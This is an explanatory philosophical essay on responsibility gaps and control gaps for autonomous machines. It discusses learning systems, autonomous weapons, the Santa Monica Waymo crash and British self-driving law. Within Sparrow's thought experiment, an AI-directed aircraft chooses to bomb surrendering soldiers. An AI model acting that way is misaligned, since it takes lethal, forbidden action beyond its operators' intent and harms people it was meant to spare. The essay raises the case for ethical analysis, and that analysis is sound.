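# From responsibility gaps to control gaps in autonomous machines

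## The responsibility gap from 2004 to 2022

A responsibility gap arises when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human deserves the blame. The worry mostly concerns autonomous machines, which decide and act without human oversight or intervention, such as a fully self-driving car or a weapon that picks its own targets. Andreas Matthias raised it for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Over the next two decades, philosophers argued about whether such gaps exist and whether they are a reason to keep some machines out of use. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp answered in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps, and that the real danger is a control gap, in which a machine has less control over its actions than it should.

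One useful case is a crash on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The automated system was driving, with no safety operator in the car (Good Morning America, *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school*, 2026). Waymo said the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The regulator opened an investigation into whether the system had been appropriately cautious so close to a school (EVmagz, 2026), so fault was still an open question.

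Suppose the system did show appropriate caution. Who is then to blame for the child's injuries? There was no driver. The engineers were somewhere else and had chosen neither that street nor that speed. The car's software had set both, but there seems little point in blaming a car. (Who should pay is a separate matter. A company can owe a family compensation without deserving blame, and Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, keeps the two apart.)

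### What blame requires

Most philosophers accept three conditions for blame, although they disagree about the details. In the version given by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) in *Artificial agents*, the person must first be a moral agent. Second, she must have had causal control, which means that she performed the action or caused the result. Third, she must have known that she was doing wrong or that the consequences would be unacceptable, unless she was at fault for not knowing. A Waymo engineer is plainly a moral agent, but it is much less clear that she caused the collision in Santa Monica or should have foreseen it.

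Even when someone seems to meet all three conditions, a further fact, which philosophers call a defeater, may remove the blame. Defeaters can be justifications, excuses or exemptions. A person has a justification when a weightier duty overrides the one she fails to fulfil. For example, she does nothing wrong if she breaks a promise to help a friend move house because her mother needs urgent care. An excuse is something about the situation, such as dizziness, coercion or innocent ignorance, that clears a person of blame for doing something wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. A drunk driver who loses control has no such excuse, because she is indirectly to blame through her earlier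 decision to drink. An exemption covers agents who lack the capacities that blame presupposes, such as young children.

Exemptions rest on the difference between minimal and moral agents. A minimal agent has goals and acts on them, while a moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on those. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) uses a functionalist view of the mind, on which a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system. On this view, a system is a minimal agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. These conditions don't require sensitivity to right and wrong. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, meets them because it registers the position on the board, has winning as its goal, and makes moves that tend to bring a win about.

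Animals and small children are the standard examples of minimal agents, and most writers put present-day machines in the same class. Köhler assumes this without arguing for it. If some machines were moral agents, as a minority of philosophers think possible, people could blame the machine and there would be no responsibility gap. The gap arises because a self-driving car does enough by itself to come between the engineer and the crash, but isn't the kind of agent that can be morally responsible for it.

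### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which for him means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With a conventional device, the operating manual determines who had that control. The user can learn from it what the device will do, and by using the device as the manual prescribes, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the device does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns her house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

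Matthias accepted from the outset that some losses are accidents for which neither of them is responsible. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society as a whole bears the cost.

In another version of the case, the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each crossing was, and uses this record to choose a route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not direct it there. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate and that she implemented it correctly. The vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars, long after she had handed it over.

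How much control the maker loses depends on the technique. An expert system works from written rules, which an engineer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can find out what it will do only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error while in use, so errors are part of the method, and because the weights keep changing, even tests can't fully show how it will behave. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, yet have had no way to predict or prevent this wait.

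Matthias argues that blame requires control and foresight. A learning machine changes its behaviour after its maker releases it, in response to surroundings that the maker did not choose and cannot predict. The maker therefore cannot control or foresee the machine's later actions, and nor can the user, so it would be unjust to blame either of them. This leaves a responsibility gap only if the machine cannot take the blame, which Matthias does not argue. He says that his problem concerns the human side of the relationship. Other writers, especially Sparrow, argued that the machine cannot be blamed.

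His medical example shows how such a case could harm a patient. An existing system learned to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. It was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. The designers made it report cancer whenever the result is uncertain, so it is very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise a false alarm. A healthy patient may therefore receive a diagnosis that causes her expense and great distress, and no pathologist is there to check it. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best she could, and that it would be unjust to hold her responsible as long as everyone knew the system's limits beforehand.

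The cancer diagnosis system is weaker evidence for a gap than the Mars vehicle. Its programmer foresaw false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers, which looks more like a justified choice than a loss of control. Matthias remarks that a society adopting such a system has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. He could reply, as he argues about lifts, that a statistic about how often a machine performs well does not rule out an error, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. But this helps only if blame requires foresight of the particular harm, and in everyday life it does not. We blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though she could not have known which child she would hit.

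Matthias concludes that society must either stop using learning machines or accept that they will cause harm for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible. He considers stopping unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that a person could verify, and "we cannot do without such systems". He argues that morality and law would have to adapt, but does not say how. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point". Later critics developed an answer along these lines.

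### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew the opposite practical conclusion for one class of machine. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the attack, which is not a targeting error. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none of its reasons could justify the killing. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers in turn everyone who might be held responsible for the AI's attack.

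The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they might not have been. They may have told the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by definition make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

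The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to regard her as a proper target of blame and, where appropriate, punishment, and that nothing counts as punishment unless it makes its target suffer. An army could lock up or destroy a robot, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and if they would owe it recompense on finding out that it was innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine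 will ever meet this standard. He compares intelligent weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions and so are not fully under their commanders' control, but do not understand the full moral meaning of what they do.

Sparrow argues from this gap to a prohibition by adding a premise about just war. He holds that someone must be responsible for each death in war, because an army that kills without anyone being responsible treats its enemies "like vermin". He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Requiring a human to approve every strike, an early version of what others now call meaningful human control, would avoid the problem for a time. But he expected the pace of combat, and the ease with which an enemy can disrupt communication links, to force humans out of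 the decision.

Sparrow's argument relies heavily on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even when the agent is a human adult, since a person who hires an assassin surely shares the blame for the murder. It is even more doubtful when the agent cannot be held responsible for its own actions.

### Doubts before 2023

Köhler compares AI systems with animals that people use as instruments, such as police dogs. A dog acts on its own, and no handler can rule out that it will bite a bystander. But there are familiar duties to train the animal, warn users of the risks and keep it under reasonable control, and anyone who neglects them is to blame for the bite. Köhler argues that unpredictability does not change this. He considers it reckless to deploy an armed robot whose behaviour nobody can predict, and he regards harm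 as an accident if everybody took due care and the risk was low.

Königs argues that a responsibility gap could occur only where the people involved were careful, and that believers in gaps have not specified which of those cases they mean. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce its risks is to blame if it injures someone, however autonomous it is. Königs allows that some gaps may exist but sees little harm in them, because they would not shield careless people from blame, and because an army that spares civilians respects the accepted rules of war whether or not anyone is answerable for its weapons.

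Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, and whoever makes them may feel guilt and face blame whatever she decides. A machine can make the choice without distress, but people are spared this burden only if they do not look for someone to blame afterwards. Danaher restricts his claim to tragic choices and reliable systems. It does not cover a crash like the one in Santa Monica, because a car that brakes for a child is not sacrificing one duty to another.

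## The argument that no blame goes missing

Königs thought that responsibility gaps, if there are any, do little harm, and Danaher thought some of them are welcome. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that there are any. They argue that when an autonomous machine harms someone, either the harm is an accident for which nobody is to blame, or the blame belongs to a designer, engineer, manufacturer or regulator whose earlier fault led to it.

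Veluwenkamp and Hindriks restated this case in 2024 and extended it to organisations such as companies and states. They also turned a point they had made informally in 2023 into a step-by-step argument that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent.

Their definition, which goes back to the 2023 paper, splits the familiar idea of a responsibility gap into two conditions: blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, and yet "no human being can be blamed for it". Opaque software or a complicated chain of command may hide the person at fault, but that person is still to blame, so there is no gap. Terrible harm isn't enough for a gap either, because blame may not be fitting for it.

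Organisations come into the debate because they can do things that none of their members wanted. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A committee of three in an employee-owned firm will cut pay to fund new safety measures only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Suppose each member votes no on a different issue, and so opposes the cut. Every issue still passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead. If it wrongs the employees, each member can cite her own vote as evidence that she opposed it.

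Many philosophers think that an organisation can respond to moral reasons and so can itself be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt this as a working assumption. They also take machines to be minimal agents, so blaming a machine could not close any responsibility gap it might leave.

### Accidents and earlier faults

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people see gaps where there are none because they overlook two things. One, which they call the no-blame point, is that a bad outcome or a wrong act need not be anyone's fault. If there is a justification, an excuse or an exemption, blame isn't fitting and so none is missing, though the harm may tempt people to think that someone must answer for it.

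Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this point against David Copp, who argued that organisations must be moral agents. Copp starts by supposing that an organisation is only a minimal agent, then describes a case in which it does wrong while every member has an excuse or a justification. It seems implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that minimal agents are exempt from blame, so if the organisation is one, the natural conclusion is that blame isn't fitting, however strongly we feel that it is. They add that Copp's reasoning would seem to imply that machines are moral agents too, unless machines are less plausible candidates to begin with.

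People also overlook that an excuse can trace back to an earlier fault, in which case the person is indirectly to blame. The usual example is a drunk driver. She lacks direct control over the car at the moment of the crash, but she had indirect control while she was still sober and could have made sure that she would not drive home.

In the drunk driver's case, the person at fault is also the person who crashes. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that these can be different people. Suppose someone sabotages a neighbour's car, and the neighbour, who knows nothing about it, hits a cyclist. The sabotage excuses the neighbour, but the saboteur may well be indirectly to blame for the cyclist's injuries.

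Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from enablers, who make its actions possible. When a dangerous factory machine injures a worker, its operators may have an excuse, because installing the safety measures was the job of the safety officers and managers. If those enablers neglected the job, they are indirectly to blame. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car, which has enablers but no operators. When it crashes, the only agent directly involved is the car, which is exempt from blame. But if its engineers' negligence caused the crash, they are indirectly to blame for it.

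The saboteur knows that she is creating a danger, and everybody knows what alcohol does to drivers, but an engineer may not know of any danger. The comparison still works if the engineer skipped tests that a careful engineer would have run, even if she didn't foresee the particular crash. It doesn't work if she did everything that anyone could reasonably ask and the car learned a dangerous habit after its release. Matthias was thinking of makers like this. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that she is blameless and classify the crash as an accident. They don't show that she had more control than Matthias supposed.

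On this argument, blame for the Santa Monica collision depends on what the regulator set out to discover, whether the car was as cautious as it should have been near a school. If it was, the child's injuries were an accident. If it wasn't, and someone at Waymo should have made sure it was, that person is indirectly to blame.

### Pettit's loophole

Pettit worried that people could exploit responsibility gaps. If nobody could be blamed for what an organisation does, its members could arrange for it to do wrong on their behalf. He took this as a reason to hold organisations themselves responsible. In 2019 a Council of Europe study raised a similar concern that large technology companies might profit from AI-driven platforms without taking on the burdens that go with them.

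Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that people can't escape blame by deliberately using the loophole. Suppose some managers set up an automated system to cheat customers, hoping that the customers will have nobody to blame. The managers don't cheat anyone directly, but they are indirectly to blame for the cheating because they planned it.

This is convincing when someone plans a harm, but most of what worries critics of technology companies is less deliberate. A company may prefer not to find out what its system does to people. If that is a fault, the indirect-blame point covers it. But even if someone is always to blame, they may not get blamed in practice. If dozens of teams worked on the system and kept poor records, an injured person may never learn whose fault it was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) calls the difficulty of identifying who is to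 blame an "epistemic responsibility gap" and treats it as a real problem that deserves its own concept.

### Is the idea incoherent?

Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case than a crash, because it bombs the surrendering soldiers on purpose. Even if its programmers and commanders took all reasonable care, it sounds wrong to call the killings an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that nobody who took reasonable care would have sent out a weapon that might do this. But Sparrow could insist that blame is fitting here even though there is no culprit, and neither the no-blame point nor the indirect-blame point rules this out. Those points explain why people often see gaps by mistake, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude from them only that anyone who claims to have found a gap has probably overlooked something.

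The incoherence argument is meant to prove more. It runs as follows:

1. An artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

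Lines 1 and 2 are the two conditions in the definition. Line 3 follows from how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". It also agrees with a common account in the philosophy of emotion, which Oimann and Tollon draw on in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Calling resentment towards someone fitting means that there is some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to resent her. Line 4 applies the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible ("reason implies can").

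To get a contradiction, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need the further premise that the artificial agent cannot be blamed. Line 2 rules out blaming only humans, so it is consistent with line 5, on which someone or something can be blamed, if the artificial agent can be. In Pettit's committee, for example, the three members might all be blameless while the committee itself was at fault. Both conditions of the definition would then hold, and the case would be a responsibility gap, though one that could be closed by blaming the committee. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe gaps of this kind earlier in the same paper. So the definition isn't incoherent in itself.

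Almost everyone in the debate accepts that premise for present-day machines, so it is easy to add. With it, the argument would still show that machines leave no gaps, if line 4 is true.

"Reason implies can" is plausible for some impossible acts, such as going back in time to prevent the Black Death, which nobody has a reason to do. Other cases are disputed. Suppose a woman has gambled away money that she borrowed from her sister and cannot repay it on Friday as she promised. Many people would say that she still has a reason to repay it then, and that she owes her sister an apology because she cannot act on that reason. A supporter of the principle would say that her reason is to apologise and to repay what she can later. Believers in responsibility gaps could say that blame can be called for when there is no culprit, just as a debt can be owed when there is no money to pay it.

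The word "can" is also ambiguous in this argument. People can blame anybody, and they often blame the innocent, so when the definition says that no human can be blamed, it must mean that nobody could do so justly. But "reason implies can" is a principle about what it is possible to do, and it is possible to blame a blameless engineer. Line 4 therefore conflicts with line 2 only if it means that someone could justly assign blame, and that claim needs its own defence.

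Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might do better to drop the principle and argue from fittingness alone. Blame is always directed at someone. On the account that Oimann and Tollon draw on, an emotion is fitting when there is reason to feel it towards its object. If the programmers, the commanders and the machine are all unsuitable objects of blame, it is hard to see what it could mean for blame to be fitting. To answer this simpler argument, Sparrow would have to explain in what sense the killings call for blame even if there is no one it would be fitting to blame.

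### Gaps between theory and intuition

One way to explain it is to define a responsibility gap differently. For Da Silva, it is a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign to anyone under the leading theories and how much we robustly intuit that someone should bear. He traces this view to Köhler, Roughley and Sauer. In their version, a gap exists when it *seems* fitting to hold someone to account to a certain degree, but either it isn't fitting to hold anyone to account, or the people it is fitting to hold to account don't deserve it to that degree.

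The incoherence argument doesn't apply to gaps of this kind. Theory and intuition can disagree without contradiction, just as a straight stick can look bent in water. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that other conceptions of responsibility gaps are useful, and they limit their argument to the idea of a real shortfall in responsibility.

The mismatch view also covers cases in which people deserve some blame, but too little for the harm done. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. Perhaps several people each deserved a little blame. If so, there was no gap on the two-condition definition, because some humans could be blamed. Da Silva counts the case as a possible gap because the blame they deserved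 seems far too small for nearly two hundred deaths.

Tracing the harm to earlier faults helps less here, because it may lead to an engineer who was only slightly careless, when the harm seems to warrant much more than slight blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would question whether it does. They criticise List and Pettit, who have written together on group agents, for inferring how much blame is appropriate from the act and its outcome. Their criticism has some force. A slightly careless driver who kills a child has usually been no more careless than one who gets home safely, and it isn't obvious that a larger harm always requires more blame.

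Da Silva does not count every wish for a culprit as a gap. Someone whose house is destroyed in a storm may look for a person to hold responsible, even if everyone did what they reasonably could to limit the damage. He sees no gap here because there is no robust intuition, and plausibly no justified one, that anyone should be held responsible. This creates a dilemma for the defender of mismatches. If the intuition only has to be strong, gaps certainly exist, but they may have more to do with our psychology than with blame. If it has to be justified, then someone really should bear the responsibility, and we must ask again who that could be. Da Silva allows that "responsibility gap" might be a purely descriptive term, so that finding a gap would not settle whether anything is wrong.

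### Comparing machines with people

Many arguments for responsibility gaps, including Sparrow's, begin by asking what we would say if a person had done what the machine did. Christian List warns that all the humans involved may together bear less responsibility than a person would have borne for the same act. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else takes on the liability.

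Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap by three conditions: a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human person who had done it would have been responsible. The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which are not actions. Himmelreich describes what a gap would be, but Da Silva lists him among the writers who deny that such gaps arise.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this use of human beings as the standard "the anthropomorphic mistake". They see no reason why what a normal adult would deserve should matter if the machine is nothing like a normal adult. They think a young child is a better comparison, because young children are minimal agents too. We don't blame young children, and we don't think any blame has gone missing as a result. If the machine is like a child, the same holds for the machine.

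The objection is that Himmelreich's third condition gives us no reason to think that blame is fitting. His definition is still coherent, since none of its conditions requires blame to be fitting. A defender could reply that the comparison is meant to show something about the act, namely that bombing people who have surrendered deserves blame, whoever does it. But whether an act deserves blame also depends on who does it. If a toddler finds a loaded gun and shoots her brother, she is not at all to blame, though an adult who did the same on purpose would be a murderer.

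A better reply is that machines take over jobs from adults, not from children. When a robot replaces a taxi driver, the people on the street lose someone who could have understood what she did to them, apologised and accepted blame. Comparing the robot with a child hides this loss. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this and still deny that anyone deserves blame for a crash, because their argument is about whether blame is fitting. It doesn't show that it makes no difference to the victims whether a person or a machine was driving.

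In Sparrow's version of the comparison with children, the children are soldiers. He thinks their lack of responsibility is part of what makes child armies so terrifying, because "no one is in control". He takes the case to show that blame can disappear when someone puts a weapon in the wrong hands. That seems mistaken, since the adults who arm children and send them to fight are surely to blame for much of what follows, as the indirect-blame point implies. But Sparrow is right that an armed child's exemption from blame doesn't make her any less dangerous.

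## What a control gap is and how it can be closed

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a control gap as a shortfall between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have or emulate. An armed child is dangerous because she can fire the gun but can't properly weigh the reasons against firing it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see a similar danger in autonomous machines. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, so it has causal control over what happens on the road, but it may lack the kind of control that keeps other people safe.

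Moral control is the ability to respond to moral reasons, which moral agents have and minimal agents lack. In 2023 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp called it guidance control, a term they took from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who divide it into two abilities. An agent with guidance control is receptive to reasons, which means that it can recognise them, and reactive to them, which means that it can act on what it recognises. Alcohol damages both abilities. A drunk driver may fail to see that a cyclist ahead is a reason to slow down, or may see it and brake too late. (In 2025 Veluwenkamp proposed a further concept, control misalignment, as one of two replacements for the idea of a responsibility gap.)

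A present-day car lacks moral control, but its makers can build it to emulate moral control, which means behaving as if it had some. A careful driver slows down near a school in the morning because a child might run out and she doesn't want to hurt one. A car emulates her if it detects the school, slows down enough that it could stop in time, and brakes when a child appears. It doesn't have to care about children or know that hurting them is wrong.

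A control gap is a shortfall in the machine's own control. If a car can't detect pedestrians as early as it should, the car has a control gap, however conscientious its engineers are. But people have the duty to close the gap, because a car cannot recognise a duty or act on one.

### Control and risk

To decide how much moral control a machine should emulate, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober driver who also has an accident, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, but who was neither negligent nor reckless. The drunk driver set off with less control than he should have had, and so exposed everyone on his route to an unacceptable risk. The sober driver is not to blame, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer that the risk she imposed was acceptable, however terrible the outcome. They conclude that an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally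 unacceptable risk.

A control gap can therefore exist before any accident. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone had a control gap for the whole drive. A car that often fails to recognise wheelchair users at night has a gap from its first day on the road, even if it has not yet hit one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap latent. The concept has a practical advantage over the responsibility gap, which can arise only after a machine has acted, because inspectors can look for a control gap in tests.

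The link to risk also gives Hindriks and Veluwenkamp an answer to Matthias, who thought society must either give up learning machines or accept a responsibility gap. In their view, people may use a machine if its risk is acceptable, and any harm it then causes is in principle an accident. If the risk was unacceptable, the enablers failed in their duty and are in principle to blame, directly for the control gap and indirectly for any resulting harm.

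One case doesn't fit this division. Suppose a car learns after its release to ignore cyclists in heavy rain, and no reasonable test would have revealed this behavior. It is more natural to say that the car has a control gap and its makers have an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say instead that the risk was acceptable given what anyone could have known, but it would be odd to say that a car that ignores cyclists has all the control it should have. They write as if a machine's control gap must always be due to a failure by its enablers. They could drop this claim without changing much else in their view, since they already accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Once the makers discover the behavior, they must correct it or withdraw the car, even if they were not to blame for it.

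Another difficulty is that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer from the sober driver's lack of blame that her risk was acceptable. This is harder to infer for machines. We often can't tell whether the engineers are to blame until we know how much risk was acceptable, so machines need a separate standard of acceptable risk.

### Safer than the average driver

The standard for machines may be stricter than the one for people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we might forgive flaws that are part of being human, but not comparable flaws in a machine that could have been built without them. For instance, we might forgive a person's occasional lapse of attention, because everyone has them, but not similar gaps in a camera's monitoring that could have been avoided.

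Suppose, with invented figures, that average human drivers have 30 injury crashes per ten million miles, careful and competent drivers have 15, and a company's self-driving cars have 20. The cars have no control gap if machines only have to match average drivers, but they do if machines have to match careful and competent drivers, even though the cars have a third fewer injury crashes than average drivers.

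British law sets the stricter kind of standard. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must set out the details in a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that Britain's roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them. The section of the Act on this statement was still not in force in August 2026.

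The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the statement, explains that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. The department takes this as evidence that current self-driving cars do better than the average driver. Doing better than average would not be enough to show that the cars have no control gap, because the law compares them with careful and competent drivers.

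The department's draft lists ten principles, mostly about how a vehicle should behave, such as responding to hazards in good time and adapting to the weather. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. A regulator therefore has to judge whether a new car has a control gap without knowing its crash rate.

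### Can a good record excuse a single crash?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that a machine's low overall risk cannot make a particular wrong an accident. They imagine an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues. If she wrongs someone, she is still responsible, and she gets no "moral discount" for her good record. They accept that low risk can be a reason to use a machine, but not that it settles who is responsible when the machine does harm.

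In a footnote, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the objection to be that their account admits any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. They reply that the standard for machines may be higher than the standard for people. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks their standard is too lax, but it doesn't answer the point about the employee, because a machine can meet even a very strict standard and still hurt someone. Suppose the company in the invented example improves its cars until they have only 14 injury crashes in ten million miles, one below the limit. If one of those crashes happened because an engineer ignored a report that the cars were slow to detect children, it was not an accident, and she is to blame for it.

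The reverse problem arises when a machine fails the standard. If the cars have 20 injury crashes and the limit is 15, nobody can pick out five of them as the excess. In some of the 20, a pedestrian may have stepped out too late for any car to stop. The enablers are indirectly to blame only for crashes that happened because of the control gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could give a better reply. The sober driver is blameless because she was driving carefully and the sun blinded her. It doesn't matter how rarely drivers like her crash. By the same reasoning, a crash is an accident if the enablers took reasonable care over whatever went wrong in it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke should be sympathetic to this, because they argue elsewhere in their paper that knowing something might go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. In their example, a traveller who takes due care on holiday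 is not responsible if criminals attack her.

This reply implies, however, that the overall level of risk determines whether a machine should be on the road but not whether a particular harm is an accident. Answering Matthias therefore requires a separate account of reasonable care.

British law treats these questions separately. A vehicle can be authorised if its risk of committing traffic infractions is acceptably low, but a single infraction gives the government the power to suspend or withdraw that authorisation. The Department for Transport also expects its principles about behaviour to help officials assess particular collisions, which a crash rate could not do.

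### The duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to avoid control gaps and to remove any that exist, because they expose people to unacceptable risks. They call this the duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty, a duty to make sure that an agent can fulfil its other duties. For example, a surgeon due to operate in the morning has a second-order duty to get some sleep. The description fits machines less well, since a minimal agent presumably has no duties of its own. It would be clearer to say that enablers must make the machine behave as a moral agent in its place would have a duty to behave.

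Designers, engineers and manufacturers have this duty for how the machine works, and regulators have it for whether and where people may use it. With so many enablers, each could assume a problem was someone else's job. The British Act guards against this by requiring every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person or company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard.

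Enablers can close a control gap by increasing the agent's moral control or by reducing how much the agent needs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways to do each.

The most ambitious way to close a control gap is to turn the artificial agent into a moral agent or, if it already is one, to restore its moral control. Most writers doubt that this is possible with present-day machines, but it is realistic for organisations. Suppose a company grows so fast that its management structure becomes outdated, and warnings about a dangerous product no longer reach anyone who could withdraw it. If the company reorganises so that the warnings reach its board, it can respond to moral reasons again.

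List would permit powerful organisations, and machines in high-stakes settings, only if they are moral agents, though a machine could also qualify if its legal representatives can bear the responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this alternative is too easy to satisfy, because nobody doubts that the representatives are moral agents, and that it doesn't address the shortfall in control. A car that doesn't respond to cyclists in the rain is no safer just because a company director has agreed to answer for it. List could say that the director now has a strong reason to get the car repaired, but the control gap would remain until the repair was made.

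Moral agency doesn't guarantee safety either. The drunk driver is a moral agent, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves ask whether a machine with full moral agency might have a bad will.

### Meaningful human control

Another way to increase moral control is to combine the machine with people who have it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on guidance control to set two conditions for this. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) adds that this person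 must understand both what the system can do and that she may be morally responsible for its effects.

A person "in the loop" can still lack meaningful control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information, and a driver who has to take over a fraction of a second before a crash has too little time. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* notes that in many accidents with semi-autonomous cars, people could not realistically have intervened in time. Under the British Act, the government must set requirements for cars that can ask a person to take over. These must be designed to give that person enough time, keep the car driving safely in the meantime, and make it deal safely with a person who doesn't respond.

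Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use meaningful human control to close control gaps, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to use it to prevent responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply it to semi-autonomous machines, whose operators can step in and correct them. A driverless taxi has no operators, so it is unclear how this version could help. Santoni de Sio and colleagues have a broader view, on which people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it, if it reliably behaves in line with their reasons and the tracing condition holds. Engineers who want a taxi to protect children could control it in this sense by building it to slow down near schools. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would do well to adopt the broader version because it covers fully autonomous machines, which raised the worry about responsibility gaps.

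### Reducing the control a machine needs

Safety engineering reduces the risk by surrounding an agent with barriers. Proactive barriers prevent dangerous events, and reactive barriers limit the damage when one occurs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give examples from organisations, such as software that caps the financial risks employees can take and a backup generator that prevents data loss in a power cut. On a self-driving car, a speed limiter would be a proactive barrier and a soft front end would be a reactive one. Both reduce the danger if the car fails to recognise a child, though neither makes it better at recognising one.

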